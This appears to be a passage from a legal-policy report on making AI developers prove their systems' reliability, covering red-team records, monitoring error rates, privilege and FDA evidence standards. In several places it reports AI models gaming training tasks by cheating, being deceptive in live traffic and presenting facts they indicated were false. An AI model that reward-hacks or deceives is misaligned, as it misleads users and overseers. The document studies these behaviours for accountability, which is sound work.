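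Kaur recommends estimating q₁ by trying the search on a model known to have the fault, and notes that almost no laboratory reports the result. An airline, for example, could put 20 wrong fare rules into a copy of its chatbot and count how many the testers find. If they find 18, then finding none in the real chatbot is some evidence that it has no faults of that kind, but if they find only four, it is very weak evidence.

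Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes a search that missed faults. The company had checked the simulated computer tasks it used to train Claude Mythos 5.1 for flaws, but training later revealed that some tasks rewarded the model for cheating. A full audit found that around half of the tasks encouraged cheating or made it possible. Anthropic had used older, less capable models for the checks and had not rechecked the older tasks after improving its process. It has since found that weaker models can catch more of the flaws if they get much more computing time, so the original checks were limited by both the models' capability and their computing time.

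### How to report effort

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card, reports over 700,000 hours of processor time spent on an automated search for ways around the model's safeguards. That figure shows how much the company spent, but a court also needs to know whether the search was still finding new failures when it stopped. The testers can show this by grouping similar failures and counting the new kinds as they go. Here is an invented record:

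| Attempts | Hours | New kinds of false answer | New kinds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 50 | 24 | 0.48 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 50 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 50 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 3,001–4,000, by a new team | 50 | 11 | 0.22 |

After 3,000 attempts, the search seems nearly finished. There is a simple estimate of what remains, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised:

chance that the next attempt finds a new kind ≈ kinds found exactly once / attempts so far.

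If six kinds had appeared only once, the estimated chance of finding a new kind would be 6/3,000, or 0.2 per cent. The new team then found new kinds in 1.1 per cent of its attempts, more than five times as often. The estimate was reasonable for the first team, which had run out of ideas, but the system still had plenty of faults. A company should therefore bring in new testers before it treats a falling rate as a reason to stop.

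The record should also list what the testers did not examine. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit is mostly in English, covers very long conversations less well and uses scenarios that don't reflect the mix of real use. That audit would give a company weak grounds for defending an answer in Polish.

### Invented accusations: a worked example

Suppose the developer of a general assistant has testers ask 2,000 questions about volunteers and local officials with clean records. Of these, 400 assume some wrongdoing, like the question about the councillor's suspension, and the assistant invents an accusation in 26 of its answers to them (6.5 per cent). The other 1,600 questions are neutral, and it invents an accusation in four of those answers (0.25 per cent), so the false assumption in the question is clearly a large part of the problem.

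To estimate how many invented accusations the model will make in real use, the developer has to know how often users ask such questions. If users ask 1,000 a year and word them as the testers did, the developer should expect about 65.

The developer can fix the fault, for example by making the assistant find a published source before it repeats an allegation about a named person. It should then rerun the 30 failed questions and add 400 new ones that assume wrongdoing. If none of the new answers contains an invented accusation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75 per cent on the rate of such answers, or seven or eight accusations a year. That bound assumes the questions are independent. The developer must also check that the assistant still reports real convictions, because a system that refused every question about crime would pass. It must repeat the tests on any later model,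 since Chang and colleagues found 81 prompts in the medical exercise that GPT-3.5 handled properly but at least one newer version did not.

Alternatively, the developer can release the assistant with a warning that it may invent accusations. The warning gives users a reason to check its answers, but it doesn't protect the councillor, who never sees it and whose neighbours may believe the accusation. Together, the log and the warning prove that the developer knew of the risk.

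If a developer does nothing about a failure recorded in its red-team log, the log is the best evidence against the developer. Like the ship's documents in *Howard Marine*, the log is a reason for doubt in the developer's own files. The log entry also records that the developer's staff rated the failure as severe.

| What the developer does | If the claimant has the burden | If the developer has the burden |
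|---|---|---|
| Never tests | No damaging log to find | Loses for lack of evidence |
| Finds the fault and does nothing | Log helps prove carelessness | Loses, because its log contradicts its case |
| Finds it and adds a warning | Log proves knowledge; warning may help against users | Probably loses to the person accused |
| Finds it, fixes it and retests | Log helps prove care | Has grounds as strong as the retest |

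An American public figure would still have to prove actual malice. A developer can know that its system sometimes invents accusations without knowing that a particular accusation is false, and it is unclear whether ignoring a log like this one would count as reckless disregard for the truth.

### Legal privilege and selective disclosure

A company may try to keep its red-team records out of court by claiming attorney-client privilege, which in the United States protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke recommend two separate sets of tests, one for business purposes and one that lawyers direct. Their model is the retailer Target, which ran two investigations after a data breach and kept the lawyer-led one private. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying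 facts, so a claimant's lawyer can ask an engineer under oath whether the assistant invents accusations, even if the engineer learned the answer only from a privileged report.

Under a reverse onus, a company benefits much less from secrecy because it needs its records to win. Eichen and colleagues warn that if it discloses only the favourable parts of a privileged report, a court may order it to hand over the rest. But a company that runs two sets of tests could still present a clean business file and keep the failures in its lawyers' file. A statute should prevent this by requiring a company that relies on one red-team record to disclose every search it ran on the same subject.

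A company can also lose the protection when its lawyers interfere with research. In the D.C. Superior Court's *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams considered messages in which Meta's researchers passed on legal advice to "remove" or "block" findings about teenagers that could increase Meta's liability. Williams held that privilege did not cover the messages because there was probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct, though she did not decide whether it had. She also held that Meta had not given up privilege merely because an executive had publicly denied burying research.

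The law on this point is unsettled. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supported Meta's challenge, reports that the appeals court refused to intervene in July because the ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error". That does not mean the court found the ruling correct. Field (2026) reports in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* that a federal judge in California had already declined to apply the same exception to certain Meta research documents.

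Claimants can also be selective about which test results they present. Inside Class Actions' *The Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (2026) describes two California cases in which courts treated lawyers' own test prompts, and the answers, as protected legal work. A claimant's lawyer might therefore show a court five accusations that the model invented without revealing how many attempts they took. The examples would prove that the fault exists, but a court should not infer how often it occurs unless the lawyer discloses the number of attempts.

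### The incentive to test less

Under the ordinary burden, a company can benefit from not testing its model, and Eichen and colleagues acknowledge that fear of litigation also discourages companies from documenting the tests they do run. There are three main ways to change this incentive, and the law has only partly adopted each.

Protected reporting would stop a claimant or regulator from using a failure against a company that found it, reported it and fixed it by a deadline. American pilots have similar protection when they report mistakes to NASA, because the aviation regulator generally may not use the reports to punish them. Texas has the closest equivalent for AI. The state's AI act, in force since January 2026, includes a defence for a defendant that discovers a violation through "adversarial testing or red-team testing", as quoted by DLA Piper (2025). The state also cannot seek a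 civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, according to *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*.

But only the attorney general can enforce the Texas act, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* explains, so its defence would not help a company that the councillor sued for defamation. The act also presumes that a company used reasonable care, according to Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State Level AI Governance* (2025), whereas a reverse onus would require the company to prove it.

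If a minimum level of testing were mandatory, companies could not choose to avoid looking for failures. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, but only for "systemic" risks such as large-scale threats to public safety. It does not require an airline, for example, to test its chatbot for false answers about refunds.

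Courts can already draw an adverse inference when a company withholds or destroys records. The tribunal in Moffatt's case did so over the missing fare, and American federal courts may do so when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit. These rules don't clearly cover a test that nobody ran, but a reverse onus does.

Companies would still have a reason to fill the log with easy questions and stop testing before anything bad turned up. A court could discourage this by asking what share of planted faults the testers had found, provided someone outside the company had planted them.

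## Monitoring after release

Once the system is in use, a company can check a random sample of real conversations to measure how often ordinary customers get a false answer, which red-team records can't show. This is the most direct evidence of how well the system works, but it comes too late to justify the company's trust in the first answers.

### From conversations to an error rate

An airline could monitor its chatbot each month in six steps:

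1. Draw a random sample of conversations from the logs.
2. Split each answer into factual claims and check them against the fare rules in force that day.
3. Calculate the share of claims and the share of answers that were wrong.
4. Group the errors by subject and likely cause.
5. Fix each cause and test the fix on new questions.
6. Record the sample, the grades, the system version and who decided what, with dates.

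A simple random sample will contain few questions on rare subjects. If 0.2 per cent of questions are about bereavement fares, a sample of 1,000 will contain about two of them. The airline can check more answers on risky subjects and then weight the results by each subject's share of all questions.

| Subject | Share of traffic | Answers checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement fares | 0.2% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
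| Other refunds | 4.8% | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| Everything else | 95% | 500 | 5 | 1% |

The weighted error rate is 0.002 × 20% + 0.048 × 3% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.1 per cent. Dividing the 54 errors by 1,000 would give 5.4 per cent, which is far too high because the airline deliberately checked a disproportionate number of difficult answers. The 1.1 per cent is a fair figure for the whole chatbot, but the airline could not use it to defend an answer about bereavement fares.

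Error rates in real conversations vary by topic. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found a hallucination in 40.8 per cent of 400 real dialogues, but in 60 per cent of those about dates and times. An airline should probably check answers to refund questions separately too, since they often depend on dates.

### Published measurements

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access then checked the answers for errors. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the results.

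| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The second column leaves out minor errors. GPT-5 Thinking made seven or eight claims per response, so if its errors were scattered at random, nearly 30 per cent of its responses would contain at least one error, including minor ones. A company that quoted only the 4.8 per cent would need to explain which errors it counted as minor, because a grader might treat a deadline that is wrong by a day as minor even if it made a passenger miss out on a refund.

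OpenAI repeated the exercise four months later for GPT-5.2. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports errors in 0.8 per cent of the new model's claims and 5.8 per cent of its responses. It also gives new figures of 1.1 and 7.3 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, so that model's error rate had fallen by three quarters on one measure and risen by half on the other. OpenAI warns that it compares against the latest versions of older models, but changes this large in opposite directions suggest that the prompts or the grading had changed as well. Rates from different system cards therefore can't safely be combined into a trend.

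OpenAI has also measured deception in live traffic. According to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 Thinking 7.7 per cent. Automatic monitors read the models' written reasoning in large samples of trial traffic from before the full release, checking for problems such as invented facts and false reports about tools. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026 and found "fabricated facts" in 322 of every 100,000 of GPT-5.4's turns. That category covers only information that the model presented as true after indicating in its reasoning that it was not, and so excludes honest mistakes, which are probably far more common.

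A specialised chatbot can do much worse than these figures suggest. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports on a Korean financial service whose chatbot answers from documents. Reviewers flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for various problems. Experts then examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 hallucinations. If the other flagged answers were similar, about 495 answers, or 21.9 per cent of the total, contained a hallucination. A bank that relied on the developer's general error rate instead of checking its own chatbot could underestimate the chatbot's error rate by a factor of ten or more.

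### Correcting for an imperfect grader

People can check a few thousand answers, but checking millions takes an automatic grader, and graders make mistakes. A grader's sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags. Its specificity is the share of true claims that it passes. The flags therefore include some false claims and some true ones:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate),

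where the true rate is the share of claims that are actually false. Rearranging this gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, and it flags 3 per cent of an airline's claims. The estimated true rate is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3 per cent, and roughly two thirds of the flags are false alarms. If the specificity is 97 per cent, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. At 96 per cent the formula gives a negative rate, so at least one of the inputs is wrong.

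A difference of one percentage point in specificity therefore determines whether the airline has a measurable problem, and the airline needs people to check the grader to measure specificity that precisely. Suppose they test the grader on 500 claims known to be true and it wrongly flags ten. Its measured specificity is 98 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 96.4 to 98.9. With the other inputs unchanged, the true error rate could be anything from zero to 2.4 per cent. If the grader wrongly flagged the same share of 5,000 true claims, that range would narrow to between about 0.7 and 1.7 per cent.

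A grader that works well on common events can be useless for rare ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, for a sensitivity of 87.1 per cent and a specificity of 96.8 per cent. If a grader with the same accuracy flagged 3 per cent of an airline's claims, the rate corrected for the grader's errors would be slightly below zero. The paper also had to assume that the classifier was equally accurate on a kind of pair nobody had checked. An airline makes the same assumption if it validates its grader on baggage questions and then uses it on refunds.

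OpenAI compared its GPT-5 grader with people, who agreed with it on 75 per cent of the claims. Its staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people. This is reassuring, but an agreement rate can't go into the formula. If 5 per cent of claims are false, a grader that passes everything will agree with a perfect checker 95 per cent of the time, but with zero sensitivity.

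Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) came close to finding such a grader in *Catching One in Five*, which studied test conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. No formula can recover the error rate from that result, because a check that never flags anything gives no information about it.

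The AI judge behind the check wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the pass-or-fail result depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, so all 220 passed. In one scenario, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy while confirming an order, and the judge filed the problem under "brand voice". If a company cited such a zero failure rate in court, its own files would still contain the judge's notes about suspected bugs.

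### Before and after the error is known

An answer can stop being defensible when the facts behind it change. In this invented record, the airline's fare rules changed on 20 May, but nobody updated the chatbot.

| Date | Event | Grounds for an answer about the bereavement deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Launch | Tests from before the launch |
| 30 April | Sample finds 1 error in 200 bereavement answers | Those tests and the sample |
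| 2 June | A passenger complains | Doubtful |
| 10 June | Staff confirm that the deadline is out of date | None |
| 14 June | Staff fix the error and test new questions | The new test |

The April sample can't justify an answer given in March, but it can support answers given in May, though less strongly after the rules change. From 10 June the airline knows the deadline is wrong, so it can't use an overall accuracy rate, however high, to justify repeating it.

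The week after the complaint is harder to judge, because one complaint may be mistaken and a large company will receive many. But the airline could have checked this one against its fare rules in a few minutes, and leaving complaints unread should not let it keep reasonable grounds to trust the model's claims.

### When the system changes

Monitoring results also become less useful when the system changes, and the customer may not notice it. At its launch, GPT-5 used a router to send each question to one of several models, and OpenAI continually retrained the router. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller model answered instead. Without web access, GPT-5 Thinking answered 55 per cent of one set of factual questions correctly and its mini version only 22 per cent, so of two people who asked ChatGPT the same question on the same day, one could have had much less reason to trust the reply.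 Someone reading a log that records only "GPT-5" could not tell which model answered.

New versions can also arrive within weeks of each other. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 August Update* the next month, and the card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If an airline switched to each new version immediately, a quarterly sample would mix answers from all three.

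Replaying old conversations is a partial solution. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. They graded the new replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release, then compared the forecast with live traffic. An airline could likewise gather realistic evidence about a new model by giving it last month's customer questions before switching to it. Replayed conversations also look much less like tests to a model than most honesty evaluations do.

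The forecasts predicted the direction of a change better than the rate itself. The method got the direction right for 12 of the 13 types of harmful content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For fabricated facts, Williams and colleagues forecast 127 cases per 100,000 turns but later found 322. The previous model's rate of 268 would have been a more accurate forecast. An airline that replays its conversations should therefore still check live answers soon after the switch.

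Rates can change even when the model stays the same. In these data, the typical variation during one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions. A sample from April is therefore weak evidence for trusting an answer given in September, even if the airline has changed nothing.

Changes to the measuring method cause a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed its simulation method too much since making them. A company that replaces its grader should run the old and new ones on the same answers for a while. Otherwise it can't tell whether a lower error rate comes from a better chatbot or a more lenient grader. The company should also watch for corrections to the developer's results.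 OpenAI revised Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the tests incorrectly.

### Complaints and corrections

A complaint points to a specific answer that someone thinks is false, and it may reveal an error that sampling missed. Complaints can't replace sampling, but they give the company notice of the error.

A newspaper can remove a false article from its website, but a chatbot can make the same false claim again in different words even after the developer deletes the original conversation. When a councillor complains that an assistant has invented an inquiry into her expenses, the developer therefore has to ask the assistant about her in many different ways, block the accusation, test the block and search the logs for other people who received it.

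Existing takedown procedures don't fit accusations made by a chatbot well. Under England's Defamation (Operators of Websites) Regulations 2013, for example, a website operator has 48 hours to forward a complaint to the person who posted the statement if it wants to keep its defence. Nobody posted the chatbot's accusation, so the operator has no one to forward the complaint to. A reverse-onus statute would need its own deadlines.

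Those deadlines should depend on how much harm the error does while it continues. If an airline's chatbot answers 50 bereavement questions a day and gets 20 per cent wrong, it gives ten wrong answers a day, or about 300 in a month. The airline may need a month to find the cause, but within hours it can stop the chatbot from answering bereavement questions and send those customers to its staff. A court should therefore look at how long the company took to stop the false answers as well as how long it took to fix the system.

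Companies should also check whether reported errors come back. OpenAI's test on conversations with user-reported errors counts how often a new model repeats the reported error. GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 but repeated the reported ones significantly less often. Results like these give a company some evidence that particular errors are gone, but much less evidence that the model is more reliable in general.

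### Keeping logs and protecting privacy

A company can't defend an answer if it no longer has a record of the conversation. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but an airline's chatbot would not normally count as high-risk. Six months would also have been too short for Jake Moffatt's case, which the tribunal decided more than a year after he spoke to Air Canada's chatbot. In England, a customer usually has six years to sue for breach of contract.

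Keeping every conversation for six years would create a serious privacy problem, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and relationships. European data-protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. The need to preserve evidence conflicted with the need to limit data retention in May 2025, when a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright claim ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted. The order affected millions of people with no connection to the case, and OpenAI had to keep collecting the data until late September.

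Privacy rules also determine which conversations a company can examine. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. Those exclusions protect customers, but the resulting rates don't cover an airline's chatbot that runs on the same model, so the airline has to do its own monitoring.

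A sensible compromise is to keep different records for different periods. The company could delete most full conversations after a few months unless someone complains, and keep the system version, the sources used and the graded samples, with names removed, until the deadline for filing claims has passed. Customers could download their own conversations. A record of a fare question is still useful without names, but a record of an invented accusation has to show who was accused, so the company would have to keep those few records intact and restrict access to them.

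### The Post Office Horizon case

Fujitsu built and ran Horizon, the accounting system in Britain's post offices. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. The Post Office insisted throughout that the system was robust.

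Fujitsu's records contradicted this. Its support staff kept a Known Error Log, which described faults in Horizon and how to deal with them. When 555 claimants sued the Post Office, the Post Office at first resisted disclosing the log. The log and Fujitsu's incident reports became central evidence in the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust.

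An error log alone doesn't prove that a system is unreliable, since every large system has faults and careful companies record them. But even a very reliable system can be poor evidence against a particular person. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month and Horizon creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It is then 99.99 per cent reliable but still creates about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft by subpostmasters causes shortfalls equally often, half of all shortfalls are false, and a court that heard only the 99.99 per cent figure would convict innocent people.

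The subpostmasters also faced a legal presumption. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Gazette reports that the Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997, as the Post Office had wanted. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which subpostmasters had little chance of producing while Fujitsu held the error log. The presumption favoured the party with the records, so it was almost the opposite of a reverse onus.

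Reform has been slow. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) announced the publication of proposals that the Ministry of Justice had requested. The ministry opened a call for evidence in January 2025, and its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, accepted that Horizon had proved the presumption flawed. In a Lords debate in March 2026, Lord Beamish pressed for changes to criminal and civil procedure rules and complained that the presumption, which he called an absurdity, would remain (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). According to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*, the minister Lord Stockwood has promised to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". In September 2026 the government still listed *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal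 proceedings* (2025) as a closed call for evidence and had not published an outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

The presumption applies in criminal cases. Mayer Brown notes that Parliament repealed the equivalent civil provision in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it, so a passenger who sues an airline should not face one. Even in a criminal case, the presumption would be a poor reason to trust a chatbot's answer, because a language model can produce a false answer while the computer and the software work exactly as designed. Horizon, by contrast, had malfunctioned when it showed a false shortfall.

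## How drug and food-safety law make the seller prove its case

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first prove that the medicine works. A British shop that has sold substandard food can avoid a conviction if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. The British defence is closer to a reverse onus for AI companies, because the seller has to prove its case only after something has gone wrong. Drug law is more useful for deciding what counts as a good test.

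### Proof that a drug works

In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture for safety, and no law required such a test. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sold a new drug. The application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected, for example because the company had not shown that the drug was safe. The company did not have to show that the drug worked.

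In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress made each new drug subject to FDA approval and required the company to supply "substantial evidence" that it is effective. This means adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims.

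The Supreme Court considered the new standard in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973, reproduced on FindLaw). Hynson sold a drug called Lutrexin for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and period pain. Before 1962 the FDA had told Hynson that its studies were too poorly controlled to support the claims, but had allowed the sale because the law then covered only safety. When the FDA reviewed Lutrexin under the new law, Hynson sent a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The FDA found this material, and some later data, inadequate and withdrew its approval without a hearing.

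The Court confirmed that the maker bears the burden of proof and that the FDA can refuse a hearing to a company whose evidence clearly falls short of the rules for controlled studies. It also noted Congress's concern that doctors' beliefs, "no matter how fervently held", are treacherous. Hynson still won a hearing because a majority of the justices thought it had submitted enough evidence to deserve one.

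That concern about doctors' beliefs was justified. Doctors had been prescribing these drugs for years, but when expert panels examined about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs on the market in 1962, they found that 70 per cent of the claims lacked substantial evidence. They found only 434 drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. An AI company that relies on satisfied users has evidence much like Hynson's testimonial letter.

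The opinion also mentions that Congress chose "substantial evidence" instead of a "preponderance" of the evidence, the American term for "more likely than not". Drug law is therefore strict mainly about the kind of evidence a company brings. A reverse onus for AI could be strict in the same way, keeping the ordinary civil standard of proof but not counting anecdotes.

### What a controlled study requires

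A controlled study separates a drug's effect from other influences on the results, such as natural recovery or a doctor's hopes. The FDA regulation *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) lists seven features of such a study. The table applies them by analogy to an airline testing whether its new chatbot answers refund questions better than its old one.

| Feature | In a drug trial | In the airline's test |
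|---|---|---|
| Stated aims and analysis | A protocol describes both | The airline writes down what will count as a wrong answer |
| Valid comparison | A placebo or another treatment | The old chatbot |
| Suitable subjects | Patients who have the disease | Questions that passengers really ask |
| Fair assignment | Usually random | Both chatbots get the same questions, or a random half each |
| Protection against bias | Patients and doctors don't know who got the drug | Graders don't know which chatbot wrote the answer |
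| Reliable measurement | A defined way to assess the response | Comparison with the fare rules in force that day |
| Adequate analysis | Suitable statistics, including a check that the groups were comparable | Error rates by subject, with their uncertainty |

The airline needs to compare its new chatbot with the old one only if it wants to claim an improvement. A drug trial needs a comparison group because patients might have recovered anyway, but the airline can check an answer directly against its fare rules. The regulation also states that if two drugs perform equally well in a trial, either both worked or neither did. So finding that the new chatbot is no worse than the old one gives the airline no reason to trust the new one's answers, unless it has separate evidence that the old one was accurate.

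Writing the plan first prevents a company from searching its results for a flattering one. Suppose the new chatbot is no better than the old one on any of 20 subjects, and the airline compares them on each subject with a test that has a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly showing an improvement. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one subject shows an improvement is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%.

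An airline that chose its subject and its test beforehand would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of being misled in this way. The regulation allows a company to leave the method out of the protocol, but its report must then explain how it selected the method.

The company also has to standardise the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form, because otherwise the results mean little. The FDA does not consider isolated case reports, and it accepts uncontrolled studies only as support for controlled ones. A company can ask the FDA to waive any of the seven features for a particular study, but it has to explain why the feature does not reasonably apply and what it did instead. An AI statute could allow waivers on the same terms, because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date.

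### One trial or two

The FDA long interpreted the 1962 law as requiring two controlled trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that the agency would normally require one trial. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

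In June the FDA published a revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft is not binding, and the FDA labels it as not for implementation. The statute has not changed, so a company that runs one trial still needs confirmatory evidence, such as good trial results for the same drug in a closely related disease. The FDA can still ask for a second trial. In its notice about the draft, the FDA says it removed an earlier discussion of treating one trial as equivalent to two because that discussion may have caused confusion.

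The argument for two trials is mostly statistical. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one trial, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary reply that companies now know much more about how a drug works before they test it, so fewer useless drugs reach the trial stage. The share of passes that are false depends on this:

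share of passes that are false = (1 − π)α / [(1 − π)α + π × power].

Here π is the share of tested drugs that work, α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and power is the chance that a working drug passes. The results below assume a power of 90 per cent in each trial.

| Drugs that work, of those tested | False passes after one trial | False passes after two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
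| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |

One trial may be enough when there is already good reason to expect the drug to work, but it is weak evidence for a drug that seemed unlikely to work. The FDA therefore suggests in its draft that a company may need to meet a stricter threshold when little is known about the disease or how the drug works.

An airline could support its own test of refund answers with the developer's results on similar tasks, much as a drug company cites trials in a related disease. Repeating the test reduces only the risk that the result was due to chance. Prasad and Makary point out that even four trials can mislead if they share a design flaw. Likewise, an airline that grades two tests against the same outdated fare rules will get wrong results from both. A drug company also can't ignore a bad result, because under the FDA's draft, a sound trial that shows no benefit can cast doubt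 on the successful ones unless there is a clear and compelling explanation for the difference.

### Approval for a stated use

The FDA approves a drug for the uses on its label. It weighs the benefits against the risks for those uses, so a side effect that is acceptable in a cancer drug could rule out a headache pill. Doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for other uses, but the company may not promote it for those other uses.

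An airline could write a similar label for its chatbot, stating that the chatbot answers questions in English and French about the airline's own fares, baggage and refunds. The airline would then test the chatbot on those subjects and have the software pass other questions to staff. If the chatbot answered a passenger's question about visa rules, the airline would have no tests to support the answer and would have to explain why the software had not passed the question to staff.

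After a drug is approved, its maker generally has to report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days. Reporting deadlines drew particular attention in comments on the FDA's 1980s rewrite of its reporting rules, according to the agency's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*. Trials before approval involve too few people to reveal every rare harm, and some harms emerge only with long use. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a long trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

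A company also has to tell the FDA if it changes an approved drug or its manufacturing process. Major changes need approval first, while minor ones can go into an annual report. This is a sensible approach for AI, since correcting a spelling mistake in a chatbot's instructions should not require the same evidence as replacing the model.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

Drug companies now use AI to produce some of the evidence they send to the FDA, so the agency has to decide when it can trust a model's output. A court would face a very similar question under a reverse onus. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) sets out the FDA's proposed approach. The version on the FDA's website is still a draft, and even a final version would only make recommendations. The guidance does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs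 or draft documents.

The FDA proposes seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk that a wrong output will lead to harm.
4. Write a plan for testing whether the output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
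7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

The risk in the third step depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The first two columns below are the FDA's hypothetical examples, and the third applies the method to an airline.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Refund answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Decide which trial participants can go home after a dose | Check whether vials contain the right volume | Tell passengers whether they can claim |
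| Influence | High, because nothing else decides | Low, because staff also measure a sample from each batch | High, if passengers see nothing else |
| Consequence of an error | High, because a reaction could be fatal | High, because patients could get the wrong dose | Moderate, because passengers could lose money |
| Risk | High | Medium | Medium |

If the evidence is too weak for the risk, the company has several options under the draft. It can bring in other evidence so that the model has less influence, test more rigorously or add development data, add controls to reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. Otherwise it has to revise the intended use or give it up. An airline, for example, could have staff confirm every refund answer before the passenger acts on it, which would reduce the chatbot's influence and the evidence needed to support it. The airline should then test the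 chatbot and staff together, because staff may approve wrong answers without reading them. The FDA likewise recommends measuring the performance of the "human-AI team" where a person is involved.

Other recommendations would work for a chatbot. The test data should be independent of the data used to build the model and should resemble the data the model will handle in use. The company should give a confidence interval for every performance figure and set stricter pass marks for riskier models. It should decide in advance how often to monitor the model and what would trigger a new test.

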